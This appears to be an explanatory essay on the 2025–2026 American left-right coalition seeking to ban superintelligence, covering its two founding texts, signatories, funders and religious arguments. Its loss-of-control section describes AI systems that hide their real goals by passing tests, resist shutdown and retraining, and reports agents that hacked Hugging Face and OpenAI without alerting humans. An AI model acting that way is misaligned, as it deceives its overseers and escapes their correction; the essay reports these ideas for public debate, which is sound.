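# Left-right coalitions against superintelligence: who joins them, why, and whether they can last

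## What has been demanded, and who signed

Since October 2025, a coalition from the American left and right has opposed building superintelligence, at least for now. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The coalition includes evangelical leaders, populist broadcasters, labor unions, progressive campaign groups and researchers who fear that humans could lose control of advanced AI. Its members agree on little else in politics. They make their common demand in two short documents, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 22, 2025, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 4, 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, organized both.

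### Superintelligence, pauses and bans

In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word superintelligence for any intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Campaigners keep that idea but set different thresholds. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Chase Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release for the Statement, wrote "most cognitive tasks" and dropped "significantly". Anyone drafting a law would have to choose between these definitions. An AI that beat every human at six cognitive tasks in ten would count as superintelligent under the press release's wording but not under the Statement's.

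Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies legislators for a ban on superintelligence, includes loss of control in his definition of the term. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous AI systems that can outcompete humanity and that no human can control. The Statement's preamble defines superintelligence by ability alone, which leaves open whether people could control it.

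President Trump has added to the confusion, because he prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Center for AI Safety points out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the term covers AI broadly in the accord. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside assessment, none of which prohibits them from building anything.

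A pause stops the development of more powerful AI until stated conditions hold. A ban makes it illegal to build superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions hold. A pause would prevent a laboratory from training its next, stronger model even if that model were nowhere near superintelligence, while a ban would let it keep releasing stronger models until it approached superintelligence. How much a ban would cost the industry therefore depends on how close superintelligence is.

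Some campaigners care a great deal about the difference between slowing AI development and prohibiting superintelligence. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI spoke in favor of "pacing" AI development in September 2026, Miotti replied that merely slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. His organization has shown congressional offices a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development for defense and competitiveness continue. Others want both a pause and a ban. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (November 2026) quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, who wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence".

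A data center moratorium differs from a ban on superintelligence because it temporarily stops construction of the facilities that house AI computers but doesn't forbid any kind of AI. A company could still train a more powerful model in buildings it already has, or in another state or country. A ban on superintelligence would let companies build as many data centers as they liked for other uses. Someone who opposes a data center in her county because of electricity bills may have no opinion about superintelligence, so her support for a moratorium is weak evidence of whether she would support a ban.

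### The Statement on Superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who later founded the AI company xAI, but the laboratories did not pause.

The October 2025 Statement has a narrower target. Apart from its preamble, it is a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad agreement among scientists that "it will be done safely and controllably". The prohibition would therefore stand even if scientists agreed that a project was safe, as long as the public still did not want it.

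The preamble lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and losses of freedom, civil liberties and dignity to national security risks and human extinction. People with very different politics could each find their own reason to sign among these. The preamble also mentions the possibility of "unprecedented health and prosperity" from AI tools, so people can sign without opposing AI as such. The institute said the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that people who agree also know that others agree, which makes it safer to speak up.

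*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, who signed the Statement, places it between two older texts. He sees the March 2023 letter as a call for broad restraint on all new leading models. A one-sentence statement organized by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023 named the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority but proposed no policy. He declined to sign the March letter but was glad at the time that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because opponents spent years using it to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI. He reads the new Statement as a request to stop only those actions that have a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about, which would allow ordinary AI development to continue.

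Newspapers and newsletters described the demand less carefully. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) called it a pause, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter called it a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description is hard to reconcile with the Statement, which calls for a "prohibition" and sets conditions for lifting it.

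The signatories came from camps that rarely sign anything together. Two were right-wing populist broadcasters: Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and now host of the *War Room* podcast, and Glenn Beck, the founder of Blaze Media. In the Reuters report *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, Jeffrey Dastin suggested that Bannon's support might reflect growing unease about AI on the populist right, while people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts in the Trump administration. Neither Bannon nor Beck immediately answered his request for comment.

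Among the religious signatories were Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* singled out Moore as one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. (The Future of Life Institute donates to Transformer's publisher, as the article disclosed.) Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The best-known scientists were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the methods behind current AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also counted seven former members of Congress from both parties, and researchers who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google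 DeepMind and Meta, the companies whose plans the Statement would stop.

Hardin's list of notable names included royalty, actors and Nobel laureates, but no union leader. Organized labor joined publicly with the Declaration, a little over four months later.

More than 800 people had signed when the institute released the Statement. By the end of October 2025 the count was almost 65,000, and on July 26, 2026 it was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. About nine in ten of the signatures date from the first ten days. This is normal for a petition that gets a burst of press coverage, but it makes the total a poor measure of whether support grew or shrank during 2026.

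The people who signed also seem to disagree about what they signed. Bengio, in a comment that Hardin collected, wrote about what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which treats it as something that might eventually be reached. Moore called creating such machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary", and a consensus on safety would answer only part of that objection. The actor Stephen Fry wrote that superintelligence would by definition be a power that we could neither understand nor control. If he is right, the condition about safety can never be met and the ban is permanent. So some signatories appear to mean "not yet" and others something close to "never". Both groups can sign the same statement as long as nobody can show that superintelligence would be safe.

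### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a much broader text, which the coalition drafted in workshops and ratified in New Orleans in January 2026. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34 principles. The published text has 33, and Chase Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, the institute's announcement of the Declaration, gives the same number. They fall under five headings:

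- Keeping Humans in Charge (7 principles) covers human control over AI systems, off-switches, honest claims about what systems can do, and independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system whose controllability is in doubt.
- Avoiding Concentration of Power (6) opposes AI monopolies and government bailouts of AI companies, and favors a broad sharing of the economic gains.
- Protecting the Human Experience (7) is mostly about children, families and chatbots. It includes safety tests for chatbots before release and labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work.
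- Human Agency and Liberty (6) rules out legal personhood for AI and defends privacy, free speech and religious practice.
- Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies (7) includes legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

Only one of the 33 principles, in the section on keeping humans in charge, is about superintelligence. Under this principle, titled "No Superintelligence Race", development "should be prohibited" unless there is both "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

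The Declaration makes the same demand as the Statement, except that it requires a consensus that superintelligence *can* be developed safely, not that it *will* be. If researchers found a reliable method of control but most of them doubted that companies in a race would use it, only the Declaration's condition would be met. The change may be accidental, but a court or a regulator would have to treat the two versions differently.

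Another principle in the same section of the Declaration, "No Reckless Architectures", may matter sooner. It rules out AI systems designed to be able to copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement, resist being switched off or control weapons of mass destruction. The prohibition has no conditions for lifting it, and applying it doesn't require judging whether a system surpasses humanity. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves, according to Common Dreams. If Wang is right, the rule on self-improvement would affect companies before anyone had settled whether a system was superintelligent.

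Organizations as well as individuals endorsed the Declaration. Conservative and religious endorsers include the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and the family, and the Congress of Christian Leaders, which Moore heads. Labor endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the largest American union federation, though the federation itself is not on the list. Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen and Common Cause endorsed it from the left. ControlAI, PauseAI and other groups whose main concern is losing control of AI also endorsed it.

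Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio signed both documents. Hinton, Mullen and Benanti were not among the Declaration's individual endorsers as of May 12, 2026, but their absence is not evidence that they refused.

The length of the list is weak evidence of broad support, because the institute invites endorsements on its website. The hundreds of names include a seventh-grader, a travel adviser, a maker of guitar pickups and several organizations that appear twice. The Declaration's significance comes mainly from perhaps two dozen organizations that have members, staff or influence over a political party.

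It is hard to tell how firmly even those are committed. In the PDF edition of the Declaration, the Future of Life Institute introduces the principles by saying that the signatories "agree with the spirit" of them. A union could endorse the text for its provisions on jobs and corporate power and merely accept the sentence on superintelligence. One organization, Project Liberty Institute, publicly expressed "strong support" for the Declaration's vision but wrote that some provisions on liability and on competition among AI companies would need elaboration. It did not object to the prohibition on superintelligence. Still, a signature under the Statement is better evidence of what a person thinks about superintelligence, because the Statement covers only that subject.

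### What the two texts leave open

The Statement does not name anyone who should act. The prohibition would presumably be a law, since only governments could impose it, but the Statement mentions no legislature, agency or treaty. The Declaration is more specific about companies. For example, it would make developers liable for defects, and executives could face prosecution. Like the Statement, however, it does not specify who would enforce the rule on superintelligence, and neither text addresses what should happen if another country went ahead.

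The Declaration does not define superintelligence. Neither document sets a measurable threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, whereas the 2023 letter used GPT-4 as its yardstick. The two conditions for lifting the ban are just as vague. It is unclear which scientists would count, how many would have to agree, and who would announce their agreement. Public buy-in could mean a run of opinion polls, a referendum or a vote in Congress. One of the Declaration's principles requires "democratic support" for decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society, but the Declaration sets out no way to measure that support.

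Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected to this vagueness in October 2025. In thezvi's account of the exchange, Ball thought that any concrete version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign, and he could not see how existing research would proceed under "until proven safe". He said he would have stayed quiet about a flat "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had supposed that the drafters added the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied to Ball that people had rightly demanded an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice.

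Tegmark seems right that a movement can state its goal before the law is written. But in his example, legislators did eventually have to pick an age and a list of jobs. The members of this coalition have been able to agree partly because nobody has yet made them settle such details. That is changing now that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that will need to define its terms.

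The missing threshold also matters more now than it did when the Statement came out. At the time, thezvi argued that the Statement's loudest critics had little to fear from it, since they did not expect superintelligence within the next few years and a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect the industry until then. In November 2026 Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". If people inside the leading companies now believe this, where a law sets the threshold could decide whether those companies may train their next model.

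Most of the coalition falls into four groups. Rice and Mullen, who come from the national security establishment, fit none of them well.

| Group | Main concern | A signatory | Text signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | Humans could lose control of advanced AI | Yoshua Bengio | Both |
| Religious conservatives | Human dignity, family and faith | Johnnie Moore | Both |
| National populists | National sovereignty, and ordinary workers against elites | Steve Bannon | Both |
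| Unions and progressives | Jobs and corporate power | American Federation of Teachers | Declaration |

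## The safety advocates' case, and how they built the alliance

Safety advocates have the most direct reason to oppose superintelligence, because they mainly fear a system that nobody has built yet, whereas a union fighting over jobs or a pastor fighting over children's chatbots can object to AI that already exists. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes safety advocates as worried about catastrophic outcomes, up to autonomous machines killing all of humanity. They base their case for stopping on how developers make AI systems.

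### The loss-of-control argument

Programmers choose each instruction in ordinary software, but developers train modern AI systems instead. They start with a vast network of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes those numbers until the system's output scores well on training tasks. The developers pick the procedure and the tasks but not the resulting numbers, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code.

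As a result, developers can't verify a system's goal, which in this argument means whatever result its behavior steers toward. Suppose one system aims to do what its developers want, while another aims at something else but behaves well in tests because good behavior scores well. Both would pass the same tests, and they would behave differently only when the second system got an opportunity that the tests never offered. Researchers have some methods for looking inside AI systems, but safety advocates don't believe these can reliably tell the two apart.

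A capable system with the wrong goal could also resist correction. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and gains more money or computers. So it would have a reason to avoid shutdown and retraining even if nobody had trained it to value survival. Philosophers call this tendency instrumental convergence. It doesn't require malice or awareness. Guido Reichstadter, who helped start the protest group Stop AI, told UnHerd that AI systems could become powerful enough to control the world "even without consciousness".

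Finally, people could not undo the mistake if a superintelligence could stop them from switching it off. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and then fixing it, which works as long as they survive the failure and still control the technology.

Someone who accepts all of this might still favor building superintelligence carefully. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" in which safety researchers take jobs at the leading laboratories or in government. They are in effect betting that methods for checking a system's goals will improve before a mistake becomes fatal. Those who want a halt think this is a bad bet, because a company that stops to check falls behind one that doesn't, and one careless developer would be enough to cause the disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute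 (MIRI) state this conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Safety advocates differ widely on how likely the disaster is. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10% to 50% chance that AI would destroy humanity, while Daniel Kokotajlo says there is about an 80% chance that it kills everyone. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. These numbers are judgments, since there are no past cases of superintelligence to base them on. The gap matters for policy because almost no benefit could justify going ahead at 80%, whereas at 10% it makes sense to ask what a halt would sacrifice and whether it would work.

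Two events in 2026 brought the argument to a much larger audience. One came in the summer, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. According to Texas Public Radio, swarms of agents worked together on the attack without alerting humans.

Safety advocates understandably point to this case, since nobody had approved the attack and the agents hacked OpenAI itself as well as an outside company. The incident is good evidence that training can produce behavior that developers neither want nor foresee. It is much weaker evidence that a system could resist people determined to switch it off, which it would have to do for the mistake to be permanent.

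On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Politicians could use this testimony about the companies, even though it wasn't a finding about AI. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Sanders argued a week later that society shouldn't let developers keep improving their products if the developers' own leaders admit to losing control.

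### How the Future of Life Institute assembled the coalition

For years the Future of Life Institute addressed its appeals mainly to experts and the industry. In 2017 it gathered more than 100 prominent technologists at Asilomar, California, where they drew up 23 principles for beneficial AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed them. In its 2023 letter, the institute asked the laboratories to pause, but they didn't.

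By 2026 the institute had given up on persuading the companies. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who co-founded the institute and was then its president, explained why to the journalist Tina Nguyen in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). He said that only the US government or the mass of humanity could meaningfully control the companies, and that the government was now backing them. So the institute turned to the public and looked for organizations that already had members.

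Max Tegmark, another co-founder, issued the invitations. He spent months talking with Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, who found the institute's outlook close to her union's guidelines for AI in schools. He also invited Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room*, first to a trial meeting in Manhattan and then to New Orleans.

About 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in early January 2026. None of them knew who else was coming until they arrived. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, the progressives who had drafted Sanders to run for president, and pro-Trump media figures. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate interests come to dominate other meetings on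 AI.

Allen was surprised by how fast the guests agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and that AI should not have legal personhood. Even the Declaration's least popular position won 94% approval from the guests. That figure is less striking because the institute chose the guests and left out the companies that would have objected. The guest list is still private, so outsiders can't tell how much bargaining went into the principle on superintelligence.

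The allies helped write the text over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Weingarten missed the New Orleans meeting but helped draft the text. She calls the alliance a "key demanding coalition", meaning a strategic partnership between political opponents. Her union could have pressed lawmakers on child safety by itself, but it expected them to take more notice if churches and other unions joined in.

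The institute adapted its public case to these allies. In Hardin's announcement of the Declaration, Aguirre talked about harm to children, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few billionaires, but did not mention extinction. Tegmark did bring up superintelligence with the news agency AFP, but his objection was that it could by definition "replace every human job", according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

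In September 2026 the institute brought the alliance together in public at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, where Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people. Maria Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what they should be. "We're not doomers," Bannon told the audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had also noted in April that the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. The institute built its alliance on the conclusion of the loss-of-control argument, without requiring anyone to accept the premises.

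### PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI

Three other organizations of safety advocates want development to stop, and each tries to win over different people.

PauseAI recruits ordinary citizens for legal protests. Felix de Simone, the organizing director of its American branch, told Transformer that anyone worried about AI for any reason may join if they agree with the group's proposed solutions. PauseAI forbids illegal activity, and some of its more radical members have left as a result. According to UnHerd, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and formed Stop AI because they wanted to use civil resistance. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said its protests are often very small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

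ControlAI lobbies legislators, which takes far fewer people. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji 2026), a hostile article, quotes a report in TIME that ControlAI wrote a British bill to ban superintelligence and consulted on the American one. Sayer Ji later corrected the headline, because ControlAI had only consulted on the American bill. His complaint about disclosure is fairer, since neither sponsor disclosed in press materials who had written the text, though the British sponsor, Alex Sobel, did thank ControlAI in the House of Commons. In June 2026, ControlAI's adviser Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, set out a plan to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally.

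MIRI spent most of its history on mathematical approaches to making advanced AI safe. It now puts more effort into persuading the public and governments that superintelligence would be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the best-known product of this work. Spitfire News reported that advertisements for it covered a subway car near Congress, and that a man came to a town hall on AI in New York after reading the book.

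These strategies attract different kinds of supporters. People MIRI convinces have a reason to want a ban whatever happens to jobs or electricity prices. Someone who joined PauseAI out of fear for her job might lose interest if Congress protected that job. But PauseAI and ControlAI can draw support from people who find the extinction argument far-fetched, and there are probably many more of them than people who are convinced by it.

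### Who pays, and whether donors manufactured the movement

The Future of Life Institute is unusually well funded for an advocacy group. Musk gave it $10 million for its research program in 2015. In 2021 it received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million and announced a $25 million grant program funded by Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In 2026 it budgeted up to $8 million for "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, it can't endorse candidates, but other safety-aligned groups spent heavily on the midterms.

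According to Ji, ControlAI's only publicly named funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first major investment round, so one of the richest backers of the campaign to stop superintelligence helped finance a company that the ban would restrain.

Critics say this money has bought a fake popular movement, or "astroturf". Their favorite example is Humans First, an advocacy group that grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced its early funding to Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, alleged that somebody had packaged the group to sell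 regulation to the right.

His outlet, The Dossier, makes a similar charge about the press in *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, which says that a center that received Open Philanthropy money pays reporters an average of more than $7,600 for each AI article it supports. The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump group, put effective altruist spending at $5.9 billion over six years. But that total includes left-of-center causes and general grantmaking, so it doesn't show what anyone spent on this coalition.

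The organizers deny that money could have the effect the critics claim. Allen told the New Orleans meeting that people can inspire a pro-human movement but not engineer one. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who now leads Humans First, said her group had taken nothing from Moskovitz and had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she joined.

Others answer that the industry is doing the same thing. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts attacking people who warn about AI. He traced much of the activity to accounts tied to AI companies, their political groups and the White House. Johnston runs an industry watchdog, so he is not neutral, but he concedes that many well-funded groups promote AI risk and that some of the attackers have no known industry ties.

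Donors' money seems to explain why the coalition met when it did and had a document to sign. It doesn't explain the involvement of the American Federation of Teachers, which existed long before anyone worried about superintelligence. According to Kate Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), the union has since helped fund Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that campaigns against industry-backed candidates. The union is therefore probably doing more than lending its name to somebody else's cause.

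The critics have a stronger case about Humans First. In March 2026 it held a nonpartisan town hall in a New York church, with organizers from the left and Allen in the back row. A month later it relaunched under Kremer as a group of "grassroots conservatives." "In theory, it was a great idea," she told the Washington Examiner, but she found that left and right work differently and use different words. Outside money had helped start a joint organization but couldn't keep the two sides together. The Future of Life Institute asks much less of its allies, who keep their own members and leaders and only have to sign a statement.

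### The dispute over populist allies

Some safety advocates think that building a popular movement was a mistake. The policy writer Anton Leicht made this case in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, a month before the Statement. He argued that researchers keep changing their minds about which policies would reduce the danger, while members of a movement commit to specific demands and treat any change as betrayal. For example, a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would now have an unworkable demand.

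Leicht also expected other causes to take over the movement. Most people who want AI regulated care more about jobs, inequality or the power of technology companies than about loss of control. A politician could satisfy them with laws that do nothing about superintelligence. Once opponents could trace public anger to safety donors, they would dismiss even genuine anger. Leicht preferred narrow groups that each speak for one constituency, such as young people or artists. In *The Devil You Know* he went further and urged safety advocates to make deals with the pro-industry right, because he expected populists to make worse AI policy if they replaced it.

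Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved into AI safety, put this worry more bluntly to Transformer. He thought passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups, and cited the quarrel over data centers' water use as an example.

Supporters of the alliance reply that AI safety became political even though its advocates stayed out of politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety advocates, by working behind the scenes, left a vacuum that lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalized individuals are now filling. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, proposes opposition to concentrated power as common ground and urges advocates to go to unions, churches and town halls.

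Some of Leicht's predictions have come true. Critics have made the astroturfing charge, and the demand has become less clear. Only one of the Declaration's 33 principles is about superintelligence. Gage reports that the people behind Guardrails Alliance think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Someone with that view might accept a publicly owned superintelligence, which would not reassure anyone who expects it to escape all human control.

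His warning about outdated demands has held up less well, because the Statement and the Declaration name no model or amount of computing power that could go out of date. The alliance was also ready when public attention came. According to polling that Johnston cites, the salience of AI rose more in about a week after Coxon's resignation than in the whole year before. The coalition can't take credit for this, but Sanders had announced his proposed ban five days earlier, so newly alarmed people had something specific to support.

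Safety advocates disagree just as sharply about partisanship. De Simone says that AI must avoid "at all costs" becoming an issue that divides the parties, as climate change did. The blogger garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, thinks this fear is overdone because partisans who adopt a popular position benefit without harming it. When Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, for instance, many right-wing users who dislike him applauded. On this view, donors should fund partisan groups on both sides, since Trump is the person who most needs persuading and many of the largest audiences are partisan.

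A few favorable examples can't prove garrison's claim, which he limits to issues as popular and prominent as regulating AI companies has become. A ban on superintelligence is a more specific demand, and Trump has already called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". If garrison is right, Republicans who worry about superintelligence will keep worrying despite what Trump says.

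## The religious conservatives' case

Many religious conservatives share the safety advocates' fear of losing control of AI. They also believe that God gave people dignity by making them in his own image, and that building a machine to surpass or replace people offends that dignity even if the machine can be controlled. Some conclude that nobody should build superintelligence, though their churches have mostly asked for less than a ban.

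### The image of God

The belief that God made humans in his image comes from the first chapter of Genesis. Christians commonly infer from it that every person has the same permanent worth, regardless of ability. Leaders of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, apply this to AI in Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). They write that people have value because God loves them, not because of what they contribute, and that Christians must not "blur the line between humanity and machine". In a 2023 resolution, the denomination had already criticized society for defining humanity by capabilities instead of by a status that God grants, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023).

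This doctrine doesn't support a ban without some further premise. If human worth doesn't depend on ability, a machine that outperforms everyone doesn't reduce it. The Baptist leaders themselves write that nothing people make can diminish human dignity. A Christian could accept that a superintelligence beats humans at every task and still consistently hold that only humans bear God's image.

Pope Leo XIV's argument is about how people treat each other. He devoted his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), one of the highest forms of papal teaching, largely to AI. It discusses transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of the human condition, and posthumanism, which in its radical forms includes the hope of merging humans with machines. Leo argues that once people see the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they will more easily accept that some lives are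 less useful or less worthy, and may then ask the most vulnerable to make sacrifices for progress. On this argument, superintelligence could do harm by leading people to measure each other by performance, even if everyone's worth in God's eyes stayed the same. This is a prediction about attitudes, and it can't yet be tested because no society has superintelligence.

Leo concludes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He wrote this in answer to people who want to transcend human nature, and in the next sentence he welcomes technology that relieves suffering. This context weakens the line as a call to ban superintelligence, though opponents could quote it as one. A superintelligence also might not surpass humanity in his sense, because he sees the capacity for relationship and love as the essence of humanity, and an AI could outperform every human intellectually without that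 capacity.

Another premise is that building such a machine would be an act of pride. In the Bible's story of Babel, people try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God scatters them. In his *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, Leo XIV (2026) warned of a new Tower of Babel in which power, efficiency and control obscure the human person. In the encyclical he rejects "technological divinization" and the promise of salvation by technical means, which comes close to a charge of idolatry, the worship of something people have made. He believes people can become "more than human" only through God's grace. The Southern Baptists made a simpler claim in their 2023 resolution, that "God alone has the power to create life".

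The charge of pride depends on the builder's purpose. It applies much more to an engineer who hopes to create humanity's successor than to one who wants a tool for curing cancer, even if both end up building the same system. A legislator who wanted to act on the charge would have to ban the system regardless of the builder's motive.

### Family, childhood and worship

The remaining religious argument is that AI could erode the family, which Leo described to the Catholic legislators as the first school of humanity, where people learn trust before calculation and love before power. He thinks this could happen if AI reduces relationships to data and simulations, floods young minds with content that distorts desire, or brings economic models that leave families insecure.

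The Southern Baptist leaders make a similar argument about the church. In their view, AI should never replace counseling, mentoring or personal discipleship (the guidance one Christian gives another). They also insist that a machine can't be a missionary, because it can't experience the salvation a missionary tells others about. A church could use AI to help research a sermon, but the preacher would still have to do the studying and teaching.

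The Institute for Family Studies focuses on children. Michael Toscano, who directs its Family First Technology Initiative, discussed AI companions, sexualized chatbots and the risk of self-harm in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family*. He argued that even a chatbot's "infinite patience" can harm a child's growth, presumably because children need to learn to live with parents and friends who get tired or annoyed.

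These worries are more concrete than the ones about Babel, but they have less to do with superintelligence. A chatbot can come between a child and her parents even if its only advantage over humans is that it is more available. Congress could ban companies from offering such products to children without affecting the race to superintelligence.

### What each body asks for

Leo asks governments for legal frameworks, independent oversight and a politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". The Straits Times' *Pope Leo urges world to ‘slow down’ on AI* described this as a call to slow the development of AI systems. That is a fair reading, although Leo's most direct defense of a slower pace is about how fast society adopts AI. He also wants to "disarm" AI, meaning to take it out of the race for commercial and geopolitical dominance and free it from monopolies. But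 in August 2026 he told the legislators that their task was to guide innovation and not to hinder it.

Pope Leo's position had not changed much by October 30. As Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, he said that people have a responsibility to guide and change AI's applications, and to reject them when necessary. He also said that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Safety advocates would agree with both points. But rejecting an application means refusing one use of AI, whereas a ban on superintelligence would forbid a level of ability regardless of its use. Leo did urge governments to adopt a ban, but on lethal autonomous weapons.

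The pope asks for regulation and, where necessary, a slower pace. Some Catholics have gone further. Paolo Benanti signed the Statement, and Archbishop Salvatore Cordileone appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, but their participation does not commit the Church.

Southern Baptists have asked for less from government. Their 2023 resolution called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI. The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* called it the first definitive statement on the subject by a national denomination. A former head of the denomination's ethics commission explained in The Christian Post (2023) that such resolutions don't bind any Southern Baptist, though he considers them a serious indicator of where the members agree. A smaller group of pastors, professors and officials, including the presidents of all six Southern Baptist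 seminaries, wrote the 2026 text to guide ministers. They ask for no law, whether on superintelligence or on chatbots.

Lifeway Christian Resources also cites a survey in which 61% of American Protestant churchgoers said they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, so church leaders who wanted to make a stronger demand might find an audience. But a churchgoer could have that concern because they dislike machine-written sermons, without having thought about superintelligence.

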